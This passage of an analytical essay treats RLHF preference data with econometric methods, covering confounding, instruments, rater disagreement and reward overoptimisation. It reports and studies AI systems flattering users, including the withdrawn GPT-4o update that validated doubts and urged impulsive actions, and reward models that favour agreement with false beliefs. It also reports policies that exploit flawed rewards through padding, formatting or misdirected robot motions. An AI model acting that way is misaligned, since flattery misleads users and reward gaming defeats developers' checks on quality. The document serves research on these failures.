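More information helps only if raters have values to apply to it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often lack such values when the question is unfamiliar or involves contested values. People usually give an opinion when asked, but some make it up on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and others answer without having one. One rater may also take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

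Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the result depends on whose answers count, but not that the remaining annotators were right. Raters who always mistake length for quality would also be consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that a preference is well founded. People also don't always recognise their own choices. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to detect that their preferences had been swapped.

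Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The problem is more serious for judgements about harm, politics and emotional support, which developers increasingly ask for.

Even a stable, well-informed preference may not be the right thing for an AI system to aim for. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions whether revealed preferences should guide AI systems at all, since satisfying them may be neither ethical nor prudent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences of any kind as the basic standard for alignment. Better data on choices can't answer these arguments, because they are about what AI systems should aim for.

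### Temptation

People also make choices that they would reject on reflection. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, models people who first choose a menu and later choose an item from it, when they may give in to temptation. Someone who wants to eat salad may order cake whenever both are available. Their orders alone can't reveal that they wanted salad, but they might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. Milli proves that comparisons between menus can reveal what people want before they are tempted, if they foresee the temptation and choose menus rationally.

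A chat service could ask users which kinds of answer they want before showing them any. Someone who votes for flattering answers might still turn flattery off in the settings. Asking in advance would help with temptation, but it wouldn't help users recognise factual errors.

### Anchoring value to one reliable signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) takes another approach, which requires a strong assumption about only one kind of behaviour. Social media users click, reply and watch for many reasons, including anger and curiosity, but a user who presses "See less often" probably doesn't value the item. Milli and colleagues call such a signal an anchor and use it to work out what the other behaviours mean.

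Let V equal 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise, let A equal 1 if the user presses the button, and let b stand for everything else the user did. Then

P(A = 1, b) = P(A = 1 | b, V = 1) P(b, V = 1) + P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) P(b, V = 0)

and there is a matching equation for A = 0. The left-hand sides come from the data. If the developer knows how often users press the button for items they value and items they don't, these two equations determine P(b, V = 1) and P(b, V = 0), and therefore the probability that a user who did b valued the item.

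Suppose that users press the button for 10% of the notifications they don't value, whether or not they click or reply, and never for those they value. If they press it for 35 of every 1,000 notifications they click on, they don't value about 350 of those 1,000, so a notification they click on has about a 65% chance of being one they value. If they press it for 7 of every 1,000 they reply to, they don't value about 70, and the chance is about 93%.

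The developer rarely knows these pressing rates, so Milli and colleagues derive them from three assumptions:

- The anchor is informative about value, whatever else the user did.
- The anchor does not influence the other behaviours in the model.
- Once a user has pressed the button, the earlier behaviours that made pressing more likely carry no further information about value.

The developer must also supply the overall proportion of valued items, the chance that a user values an item despite pressing the button, and how common those earlier behaviours are among valued and unvalued items.

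Milli and colleagues tried the method on three days of Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. They assumed that users never press "See less often" for something they value, and compared three models of how behaviours are related. For each behaviour, the table gives the estimated probability that a user who did it valued the notification.

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent, given value | Clicking and opening don't affect the button | Full model |
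|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The differences arise because people often open a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. A model that does not account for this treats clicking as a sign of dislike.

The full model's ordering looks sensible, but this is weak evidence that the model is right, because Milli and colleagues added the link from clicking to the button after a simpler model had given implausible results. They also set the proportion of valued notifications to one half. To estimate how common clicking and opening were among valued notifications, they assumed that users valued none of the notifications sent at random, which they describe as a heuristic that needs care. They suggest checking the estimates against surveys of what users value,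 which would be a better test, but they did not report such a check.

An anchor is an example of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Developers assume that one kind of choice reflects value, rather than every choice, and they can investigate this assumption by asking users why they made that choice. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

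For human feedback, the anchor would have to respond to the quality that raters can't see. A "bad answer" button would fail the first assumption for hidden errors, because a user who never learns that an answer is wrong has no reason to press it. A later signal might work better. A programmer who removes a model's code a week after accepting it has probably found a fault in it, and the model's developer could use such removals to learn which features of code win approval without making it more useful. An equivalent signal is much harder to think of for advice about history or health, where people may act on a mistake for years without tracing it back to the answer.

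## Whether feedback data contain anything like market shares

Berry and Haile's inversion starts from market shares. A response pair has a comparable share only if enough people rate it, and in many data sets each pair is rated only once.

When a pair has only one vote, the observed share is always 0 or 1 and its log-odds are infinite. Pooling votes from many pairs can make the log-odds finite, but it also averages over unobserved quality, ξ, which differs between pairs, and this changes the estimate.

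Suppose ξ is +2 in half of all pairs and −2 in the other half, and a friendly greeting adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the first answer. The developer adds the greeting at random, so there is no confounding.

| Pairs | Chosen without greeting | Chosen with greeting |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = +2 | 88% | 95% |
| ξ = −2 | 12% | 27% |
| All | 50% | 61% |

The log-odds of 61% are 0.45, less than half the true effect of 1, and collecting more pairs would not change this. The 0.45 estimate correctly predicts the average result of adding the greeting to pairs like these, but it fails for other pairs. If the two answers are equally good, for example, the greeting raises the first answer's share from 50% to 73%, while 0.45 predicts 61%.

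Pooling distorts comparisons between features less. If ξ is unrelated to all of them, their effects shrink by roughly the same factor, so the developer can still tell that a greeting is worth twice as much as a joke. Pooling can also preserve the direction of an effect. In the answer-length example, a higher random length target would lower the win rate even with one vote per pair, so the instrument would recover the sign of the effect but not its size.

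### Why instruments give bounds

Instruments generally identify less from single choices than from shares. In *An instrumental variable model of multiple discrete choice*, Chesher, Rosen and Smolinski (2013) study people choosing among several options when some features are confounded. They assume that the instruments do not enter utility and are independent of its unobserved parts, but they assume nothing about how the confounded features arise. The data then identify a set of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and Chesher and colleagues derive the exact limits of that set.

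A simpler invented example shows where the range comes from. Answers are either short or long, each pair gets one vote, and a random instruction tells the model to write more.

| | Long, wins | Long, loses | Short, wins | Short, loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Told to write more | 42% | 28% | 14% | 16% |

The instruction raises the proportion of long answers from 30% to 70% and the win rate from 50% to 56%. If it never makes an answer shorter, it lengthens 40% of them. Dividing the 6-point rise in win rate by 0.4 gives an average gain of 15 points for those answers.

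The other 60% have the same length with or without the instruction. Half of these are always short and win 47% of the time, and half are always long and win 67% of the time. Assuming extra length never loses a vote, the short ones would win between 47% and 100% of the time if made long, and the long ones would win between 0% and 67% of the time if made short. Making every answer long instead of short would therefore raise the overall win rate by somewhere between 6 and 42 points, and more votes would not narrow this range.

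The developer could get a single number by assuming that the 15 points apply to everyone, or by specifying how ξ and length vary together. A stronger instruction would also help. If it fixed the length exactly, no answers would be always short or always long, and the range would shrink to a single number. But that number would be an average change in win rates, and without further assumptions the developer still would not know how far length shifts the log-odds within a pair.

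### How many people rate each pair

Feedback data usually contain one vote per pair. To imitate this, *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four votes available for each pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) needed reliable choice probabilities, but most data sets had too few human raters, so it used votes generated by a language model.

Some public data sets do have several raters per pair. In MultiPref, which *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studies, two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses MultiPref and votes on summaries of Reddit posts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes another set, released by NVIDIA. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, part of which has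 many raters per prompt. Infinity-Chat, from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), has the largest panels of raters among these sets.

| Data | Size | Raters for each item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5, with 3 votes kept | Wang and colleagues |
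| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Jha |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 pairs | 7.6 on average | Halpern and colleagues |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | 2,582 prompts | At least 10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Infinity-Chat, pairwise part | 500 pairs | 25 | *Artificial Hivemind* |

More specialised studies also use large panels. Fifteen people judged every comparison of emotional-support conversations in *HEART* (2026), and between 9 and 19 people judged each pair of images in the main part of *HPSv3* (2025).

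### Unanimous pairs

Even with a few raters per pair, the votes will often be unanimous, making the pair's log-odds infinite again. If 80% of all possible raters would choose answer A, four raters will vote unanimously 41% of the time. Dropping unanimous pairs would mostly remove those with a large positive or negative ξ. A common fix is to add half a vote to each side before taking log-odds, but this pulls the log-odds of lopsided pairs towards zero.

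In the greeting example, with unlimited pairs, the estimates would be as follows.

| Votes per pair | Estimated effect (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 1, pooled across pairs | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.95 |

Four raters per pair, as in MultiPref, hardly improve on pooling. Twenty-five raters per pair nearly solve the problem, and the number of pairs does not have to be very large. In the answer-length example, 500 pairs with 25 votes each would give the instrument's estimate a standard error of about 0.05, against a true effect of −0.2. Infinity-Chat's pairwise part is that size, but nobody randomised length targets in it.

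Two votes per pair are enough for a rewriting experiment if the link is logistic. Suppose one rater sees the original pair and another sees it with the greeting added to the first answer. The first answer wins only with the greeting in 17.5% of pairs and only without it in 6.4%. The ratio of these figures is 2.72, and its logarithm is 1, the true effect. This ratio equals the odds that the first answer wins with the greeting divided by the odds that it wins without it. ξ cancels in that division, so the result is the same for every pair. Economists call this method conditional logit. It works only if the rewrite changes nothing else that raters care about and the greeting has the same effect on all of them.

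A share also depends on whom the developer hires. Jha finds that MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed among themselves and the crowd workers agreed among themselves, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. When they did, the winner's share was 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so its log-odds were plus infinity in one and minus infinity in the other. An economist studying car sales doesn't have to choose a population, because the buyers are the people whose demand matters.

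### Raters who want different things

Even an exact share can mislead if raters' tastes differ. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume the developer wants the answer with the highest average utility, and show that standard reward learning can miss it. In a version of their example, 70% of users prefer a new answer to the old one by 1 unit, and 30% prefer the old one by 4 units. The new answer is worse on average, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But it gets 73% of the first group's votes and 2% of the second's, or 52% overall, so a Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher reward. If the minority preferred the old answer by 100 units instead of 4, the new answer would still get 51%.

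Votes measure strong preferences poorly because someone already almost certain to choose the old answer can hardly become more likely to choose it. Aouad and colleagues prove a general version of this result for utilities that are weighted sums of features, when the differences in features are normally distributed. The standard method then recovers, up to scale, a weighted average of people's tastes that gives the least weight to those whose choices are most predictable.

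Researchers call unrecorded differences of this kind hidden context. As Aouad and colleagues note, Siththaranjan and others proved that standard reward learning with hidden context amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

Aouad and colleagues propose using only which answer most people choose, and finding a reward function that agrees with as many votes as possible. If tastes are spread symmetrically around their average, the answer with the higher average utility always wins the majority, so this method ranks answers correctly. In simulations with users modelled on real people, disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%, even though the researchers did not impose symmetry.

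The method does not fix the example above. Tastes there are lopsided, so a majority prefers the worse answer, and a rule that follows majorities will choose it too. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no method can, in general, recover average utility from such data.

The model measures each person's utility in units of the randomness in their own choices, so someone who votes very consistently appears to care a great deal, though they may just be more careful or know more about the subject. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires an assumption about how this randomness differs between them, which can't be tested from the votes.

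### Correlated tastes

People who like one formal answer probably like other formal answers. A developer who wants to personalise responses needs to know these correlations, but cannot infer them from pairwise shares. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when utilities follow a joint normal distribution and there are three or more answers, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce the same pairwise shares.

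Suppose three answers are equally popular on average. Every comparison between two of them splits 50–50, however raters' tastes for them are correlated. Choices among all three can reveal those correlations. If two of the answers are formal and nearly identical and the third is chatty, about half of raters will choose the chatty answer and a quarter will choose each formal one. If tastes for the three were equally varied and unrelated, each would get a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices among three are enough to identify all the average tastes and their correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. Several votes by the same person might provide similar information if their tastes stay fixed between votes.

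Zhang and colleagues have data of this kind. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, each participant saw 20 of 60 fixed prompts, and everyone who saw a given prompt chose among the same four responses. Each prompt received an average of 5,000 choices, so the share choosing each response is a market share in almost the ordinary sense. However, there are only 60 "markets", and the responses differ in the values they express, such as religious or secular advice, rather than in a randomly assigned feature that could serve as an instrument.

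The survey also shows how much depends on which options people see. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked the model to write four responses with diverse values, 60% did. If every response in a set is secular, even perfectly measured shares can't be used to infer the demand for religious ones.

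### An unknown link

A developer with single votes may also doubt that the logistic curve is the right link between reward differences and win probabilities. The estimators in Kallus's *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* do not require choosing a link in advance. The simplest estimator considers many candidate language models. Each candidate implies a difference in reward between any two answers, based on how much more likely it makes each answer than the original model did. For each candidate, the method finds the increasing curve from these differences to win probabilities that best fits the votes. It then keeps the candidate with the best fit.

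Kallus does not need to identify the scale of the reward, because the developer sets it by choosing how much the model may differ from the original.

The approach suits pooled votes. If ξ is unrelated to the recorded features, averaging over it replaces the logistic curve with a flatter one, which a method that estimates the curve can allow for. In the greeting example, the developer would not learn that the effect is 1, but could still compare the greeting with other features. But estimating the curve does not remove confounding. If better answers are longer and the reward can depend only on length, the estimated effect of length will still include the effect of quality.

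The method, like the earlier derivation with one instrument and a known link, also needs the same curve to apply to every pair. Recent evidence from the Arena comparison site suggests that one curve may not be enough.

### Similar answers

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They tested whether one Bradley–Terry score per model also predicts votes between closely related models, and estimated how much larger the log-odds were for pairs of related models than for unrelated pairs with the same score gap.

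| Relationship | Log-odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models imply that it would win 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, though with wide margins of error.

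A likely reason is that similar models share most of the qualities on which tastes differ. If two answers are equally chatty, a rater's taste for chattiness doesn't affect the vote, which then depends on the remaining differences. Under the normal model, if tastes for unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between tastes for two similar models. Xing's theory of limited attention would suggest the opposite, that majorities are weaker when answers are hard to tell apart. Versions of a model did tie more often than unrelated models (44% of votes versus 35%), but the votes between them that were not ties were more one-sided.

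So the same share can correspond to different gaps in quality, depending on how similar the answers are. An analyst who inverts every share with one curve will overstate the gap between similar answers. This could affect rewriting experiments, because an answer and its rewrite are very similar. If the multiplier of 1.37 applied to them, a length effect of −0.2 between unrelated answers would appear as −0.27 between an answer and its rewrite. Bakshi and colleagues treat any extension to reward models as a hypothesis, since Arena scores each model across many prompts and a reward model scores individual answers.

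Allowing for similarity roughly halved an error of about 9% in the predicted odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

### Rising standards

Arena voters can also say that both answers are bad. This choice resembles the outside option in a market, so it might seem to supply the fixed zero that comparisons between answers lack.

But this zero changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million blind votes between models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair of models, the proportion of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the proportion rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

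The increase remained after adjustments for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, so harder prompts probably don't explain it. A change in who voted probably doesn't either, since the increase also appeared when the same voter judged the same two models at different times. (The data identify voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.) The most natural explanation is that people came to expect more as new models improved.

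Comparisons between the two answers were much more stable. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so developers can combine relative votes from different months of that year with some confidence, but not absolute votes.

Berry's logit formula shows how large the error could be. Suppose that 20% of votes are ties and the stronger model wins 60% of the decisive ones. When the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's share falls from 38.7% to 34.0%, and ln s − ln s₀ falls from 0.91 to 0.38. An analyst would conclude that an unchanged model had become worse by about half a unit. Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed most of the drift by estimating it from other unchanged models in the same month, so a developer who regularly includes some old answers in new data could correct for it.

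### Which comparisons get recorded

Shares also depend on which pairs enter the data and which votes remain there. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, study this using purchases from an online wine shop. A comparison is observable only if the customer came across both wines, so popular wines appear too often. To correct for this, Chen, Fuh and Tsai estimate each wine's chance of being noticed, multiply the two chances to get the chance for the pair, and weight each comparison by the inverse. If one kind of wine has a 50% chance of being noticed and another has a 10% chance, a comparison between two wines of the first kind gets a weight of 4, and a comparison between two of the second kind gets a weight of 100.

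Developers usually know how often they showed each pair, so they can calculate part of this weight exactly, but they may not know why some raters skipped a pair. If raters skip pairs that look alike, the chance that a pair gets a vote depends on the two answers together, and multiplying a separate chance for each answer gives the wrong weight.

If the Bradley–Terry model were correct and the comparisons linked all the answers, the mix of comparisons would not matter with unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the model is wrong, fitting it gives the closest approximation to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Changing the mix of comparisons can therefore change the approximation even if people's choices stay the same. In Xing's example, A beat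 both B and C, but a model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranked B first. If A were compared with B three times as often as either was compared with C, the same model would rank A first.

Some developers also discard votes that disagree with the others. HelpSteer3-Preference collected three to five votes per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and removed pairs where even those three differed widely. This was meant to exclude careless votes and overly subjective tasks, but it distorts shares. If five raters can vote only for A or B, at least three always agree, so the three votes kept are always unanimous. A pair where 60% of raters favour A would be recorded as unanimous for A 68% of the time and for B 32% of the time. The real scale has six levels of preference, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. HPSv3 trained only on image pairs where the confidence in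 the raters' agreement exceeded 95%.

Filtering like this may well produce a better reward model for choosing between clearly good and clearly bad answers. But it makes the data much less useful for identification, which needs pairs whose shares are far from both 0 and 1. Developers could serve both purposes by publishing every vote and letting users of the data decide which to drop.

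## Whether confounding matters once the reward is optimised

A reward model can give length the wrong sign and still pick the better answer most of the time, so the causal effect of length may not be worth estimating. That depends on whether a developer uses the reward to predict votes on answers like those in the data, to choose among several answers from one language model, or to train a language model to write answers that score well.

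Prediction doesn't require knowing the causal effect. In the invented example of answer length, the regression slope of +0.3 gives the best prediction when only length is observed, even though the causal effect of length is −0.2.

Choosing among answers works in much the same way. Suppose a model's answers to one prompt vary as in the example, so that an answer's value is −0.2 times its length plus its quality, and length is z + ξ. The confounded reward favours length, so a developer who uses it to choose among 16 answers keeps the longest. On average, that answer is 2.5 units longer than a typical one, and half of the extra length reflects higher quality, so its value is higher by −0.5 + 1.25 = 0.75. The confounded reward does better here than the true effect of length alone, because a developer who knew that effect but had no measure of quality would keep the shortest answer, whose value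 is on average 0.75 below that of a typical one.

This procedure is called best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts how well best-of-N works, but that the results of training also depend on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can produce worse results in training than a less accurate one.

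Best-of-N does need the correlation to hold among the answers it compares. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) drew eight answers from a model and kept the longest. Language-model judges preferred it to an ordinary answer 57% of the time on technical questions but only 48% of the time on general questions, although longer answers tended to be preferred in both sets of training data.

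### What training changes

In theory, training is also a kind of selection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result that ideal training, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, gives each answer

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/τ)

where τ is the weight on the penalty. Best-of-N reweights the original model's answers too, by a different formula. In both cases a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weights among the original answers. If 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and those answers all score one unit more than the rest, ideal training with τ = 1 raises their share to 40%. If only 1% agree, the share rises to less than 3%.

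Reweighting answers by length alone would not change the average quality of answers of any given length. In the length example, ideal training would therefore be as harmless as best-of-N, because each extra unit of length would still come with half a unit of quality on average.

Actual training adjusts the model's parameters rather than sorting finished answers. If the reward depends only on length, an adjustment that adds filler raises the reward as much as one that adds substance, and filler is usually easier to add. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about formatting, which a model can change more easily than it can improve the content. Let q be the quality that comes with each unit of length added in training. The value of an answer then changes by q − 0.2 per unit, which is +0.3 at the original q of 0.5, zero at 0.2, and −0.2 for pure padding.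 The developer needs the causal effect here because the correlation in the old data no longer describes how much quality comes with the added length.

Training can also lead the model to give answers unlike any in the data. It can make a one-in-a-million answer common, whereas best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as likely, which still leaves it very rare. Berry and Haile's theorem identifies demand only at combinations of quality and price that occur in the data, and the same limit applies here. Even a perfect instrument for lengths between 100 and 400 words does not identify preferences over answers of 2,000 words.

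### High test accuracy, poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied simulated robot tasks for which they knew the true reward. For each task, they used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons without error, then fitted a reward model to them. They then trained one robot on the fitted reward and another on the true reward.

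| Task | Test accuracy of fitted reward | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The optimisation itself worked. In every task, the robot trained on the fitted reward scored higher on that reward than the successful robot did.

In the feeding task, most training examples approached the patient's mouth from the front, where moving the spoon further in one direction brought it closer. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The two rules agree on most of the training data, but they disagree once the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot carried it on behind the patient's head.

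The reward model's inputs included everything relevant in these three tests, so the tests demonstrate the problem of range more than the problem of unobserved quality. Another test comes closer to demonstrating unobserved quality. Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in a version of the feeding task, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot that had the same restricted view but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

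A more flexible reward model can be less accurate once the reward is optimised. In one comparison, the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training data (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the data the robot produced after optimisation (0.71 against 0.60). Penalising the robot for leaving the training data didn't help either, apparently because the robot learned to exploit the penalty.

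These networks were small, and the failure didn't always occur. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the largest data set ranked the better policy first. Still, a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have had no reason to expect the failures in the table.

### Length and lists in language models

Singhal and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama-7B models on rewards fitted to three sets of preferences. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, grouping them in bands of 20 tokens. Within these bands, only 2% of the gain remained on general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions.

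They then replaced the fitted reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On general questions, judges preferred answers from the model trained on this reward to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the fitted reward. The judges were language models and may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because these answers averaged 118 tokens, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 and won only 48% of the time.

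Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting kept the model from lengthening its answers with repetition, so it added more description instead. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and won 53% of the time. In the length example, the penalty may have raised q. So a crude reward can improve answers somewhat if something else limits how the model can increase it.

Zhang and colleagues show that a small amount of data can bias a reward model. They removed every answer containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. In test pairs that differed only in whether the answer used a list, the model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data (roughly 500 pairs). Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the figure for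 bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

The other pairs contained no lists, so the added pairs were the only direct evidence about lists, which helps explain their effect. A few hundred pairs can therefore determine how a reward model treats a feature that hardly varies in the rest of the data. If those pairs came from careful human judgements, the model might learn to treat the feature correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also optimised against a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. Best-of-N sampling, with up to 256 answers per prompt, raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. For training, they mainly used a different starting model that formatted its answers less.

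| Method | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Continuous reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The different starting points make it hard to compare training with best-of-N directly. The comparison between one round and three is cleaner because both used the same number of prompts. With three rounds, the model learned from its own increasingly formatted answers. Its win rate on an automatic test that adjusts for length also rose from 10% to 33%, so a developer watching that score would have seen only improvement.

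### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful for prediction, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't attribute the whole failure to the ratings.

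OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small randomised trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

The trial suggests that the problem was treating approval as value, rather than confounding, where agreeable answers get credit for approval that was really due to helpfulness. If users did prefer the new model, OpenAI would still have had reason to make its answers more agreeable, even with a perfect estimate of the effect of agreement on approval.

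Shapira and colleagues measured the same tendency in public reward models. For each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it.

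### Current reward models

Newer reward models have no fewer confounded features than older ones, but their biases are different. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They compared correct and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, in concise and wordy versions. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty.

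Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against one of these newer reward models. Without a length correction, its accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at their original levels, so optimising an imperfect reward does not always cause visible harm. When they added a length penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Some of the lost accuracy may instead have come from the model having less room to work out an answer.

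They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can guarantee that a correction will work, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer. In their proof, four cases have identical test data and the same corrected reward but different starting models. Training succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias to a new feature in a third, and lowers quality in the fourth. To distinguish them, a developer has to examine what the trained model writes, measure the true quality of that writing, and track features that the correction was not meant to change.

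### The trained model as a firm

A firm chooses its products' features according to the demand it expects. Similarly, training shapes a model's responses according to the votes that a reward model predicts, so the next round of feedback contains features that the last reward selected. Economists can often consider only price changes, which leave the product as it is, whereas a developer who trains a model is changing the product.

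New feedback helps if it separates length from quality. Suppose training has added two units of padding to every answer in the length example. The padding's effect on the next regression depends on which answers raters compare.

| Pairs in the new round | Regression slope on length |
|---|---|
| Both answers from the new model | +0.30 |
| Both from the new model, with the variance of z cut from 1 to 0.25 | +0.60 |
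| One answer from each model, in random order | +0.05 |

When both answers come from the new model, the padding cancels, so the developer learns nothing about it. The confounding gets worse if training also makes the model's style more uniform, because the remaining length differences are mostly due to quality. Comparing the new model with the old one adds length differences unrelated to quality and removes half of the bias. The developer can also use the choice of model as an instrument, which gives −0.2 exactly, but only if training changed only the padding.

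Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a large reward model in place of human raters. Each round collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers. The gap between the fitted and true rewards tended to shrink but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting from the original model each round was safer than continuing from the last one, which often failed to recover from early mistakes. The simulated rater's standards stayed fixed, so results may be worse with real human feedback.

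Over 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons among ten new robot attempts and between those attempts and the old ones, but the fitted reward still produced poor behaviour despite its low test error. Zhang and colleagues kept the same reward model through all three rounds of their experiment, so the extra rounds added more optimisation but no new evidence about what people wanted.

Selection between rounds can also bias an instrumental estimate. Let z and ξ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that length is 2, 0 or −2, and suppose that a reward model discards the shortest answers before raters compare the rest with a standard rival. The remaining answers with a low length target all have high quality, because the low-quality ones were short enough to be discarded. Those with a high target have average quality. The estimated effect of length is now −1.2 instead of −0.2, even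 though the developer assigned the targets at random. To avoid this, raters would have to judge a sample of answers that no reward model had filtered.

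## Agents who choose in sequence

The market model treats each choice separately, but many choices also change what a person can do next. Someone who buys a printer is deciding which ink to buy for years, and a programmer who skips the tests today may be afraid to release the code tomorrow. These choices depend on both what people like now and what they expect later, and an analyst has to separate the two.

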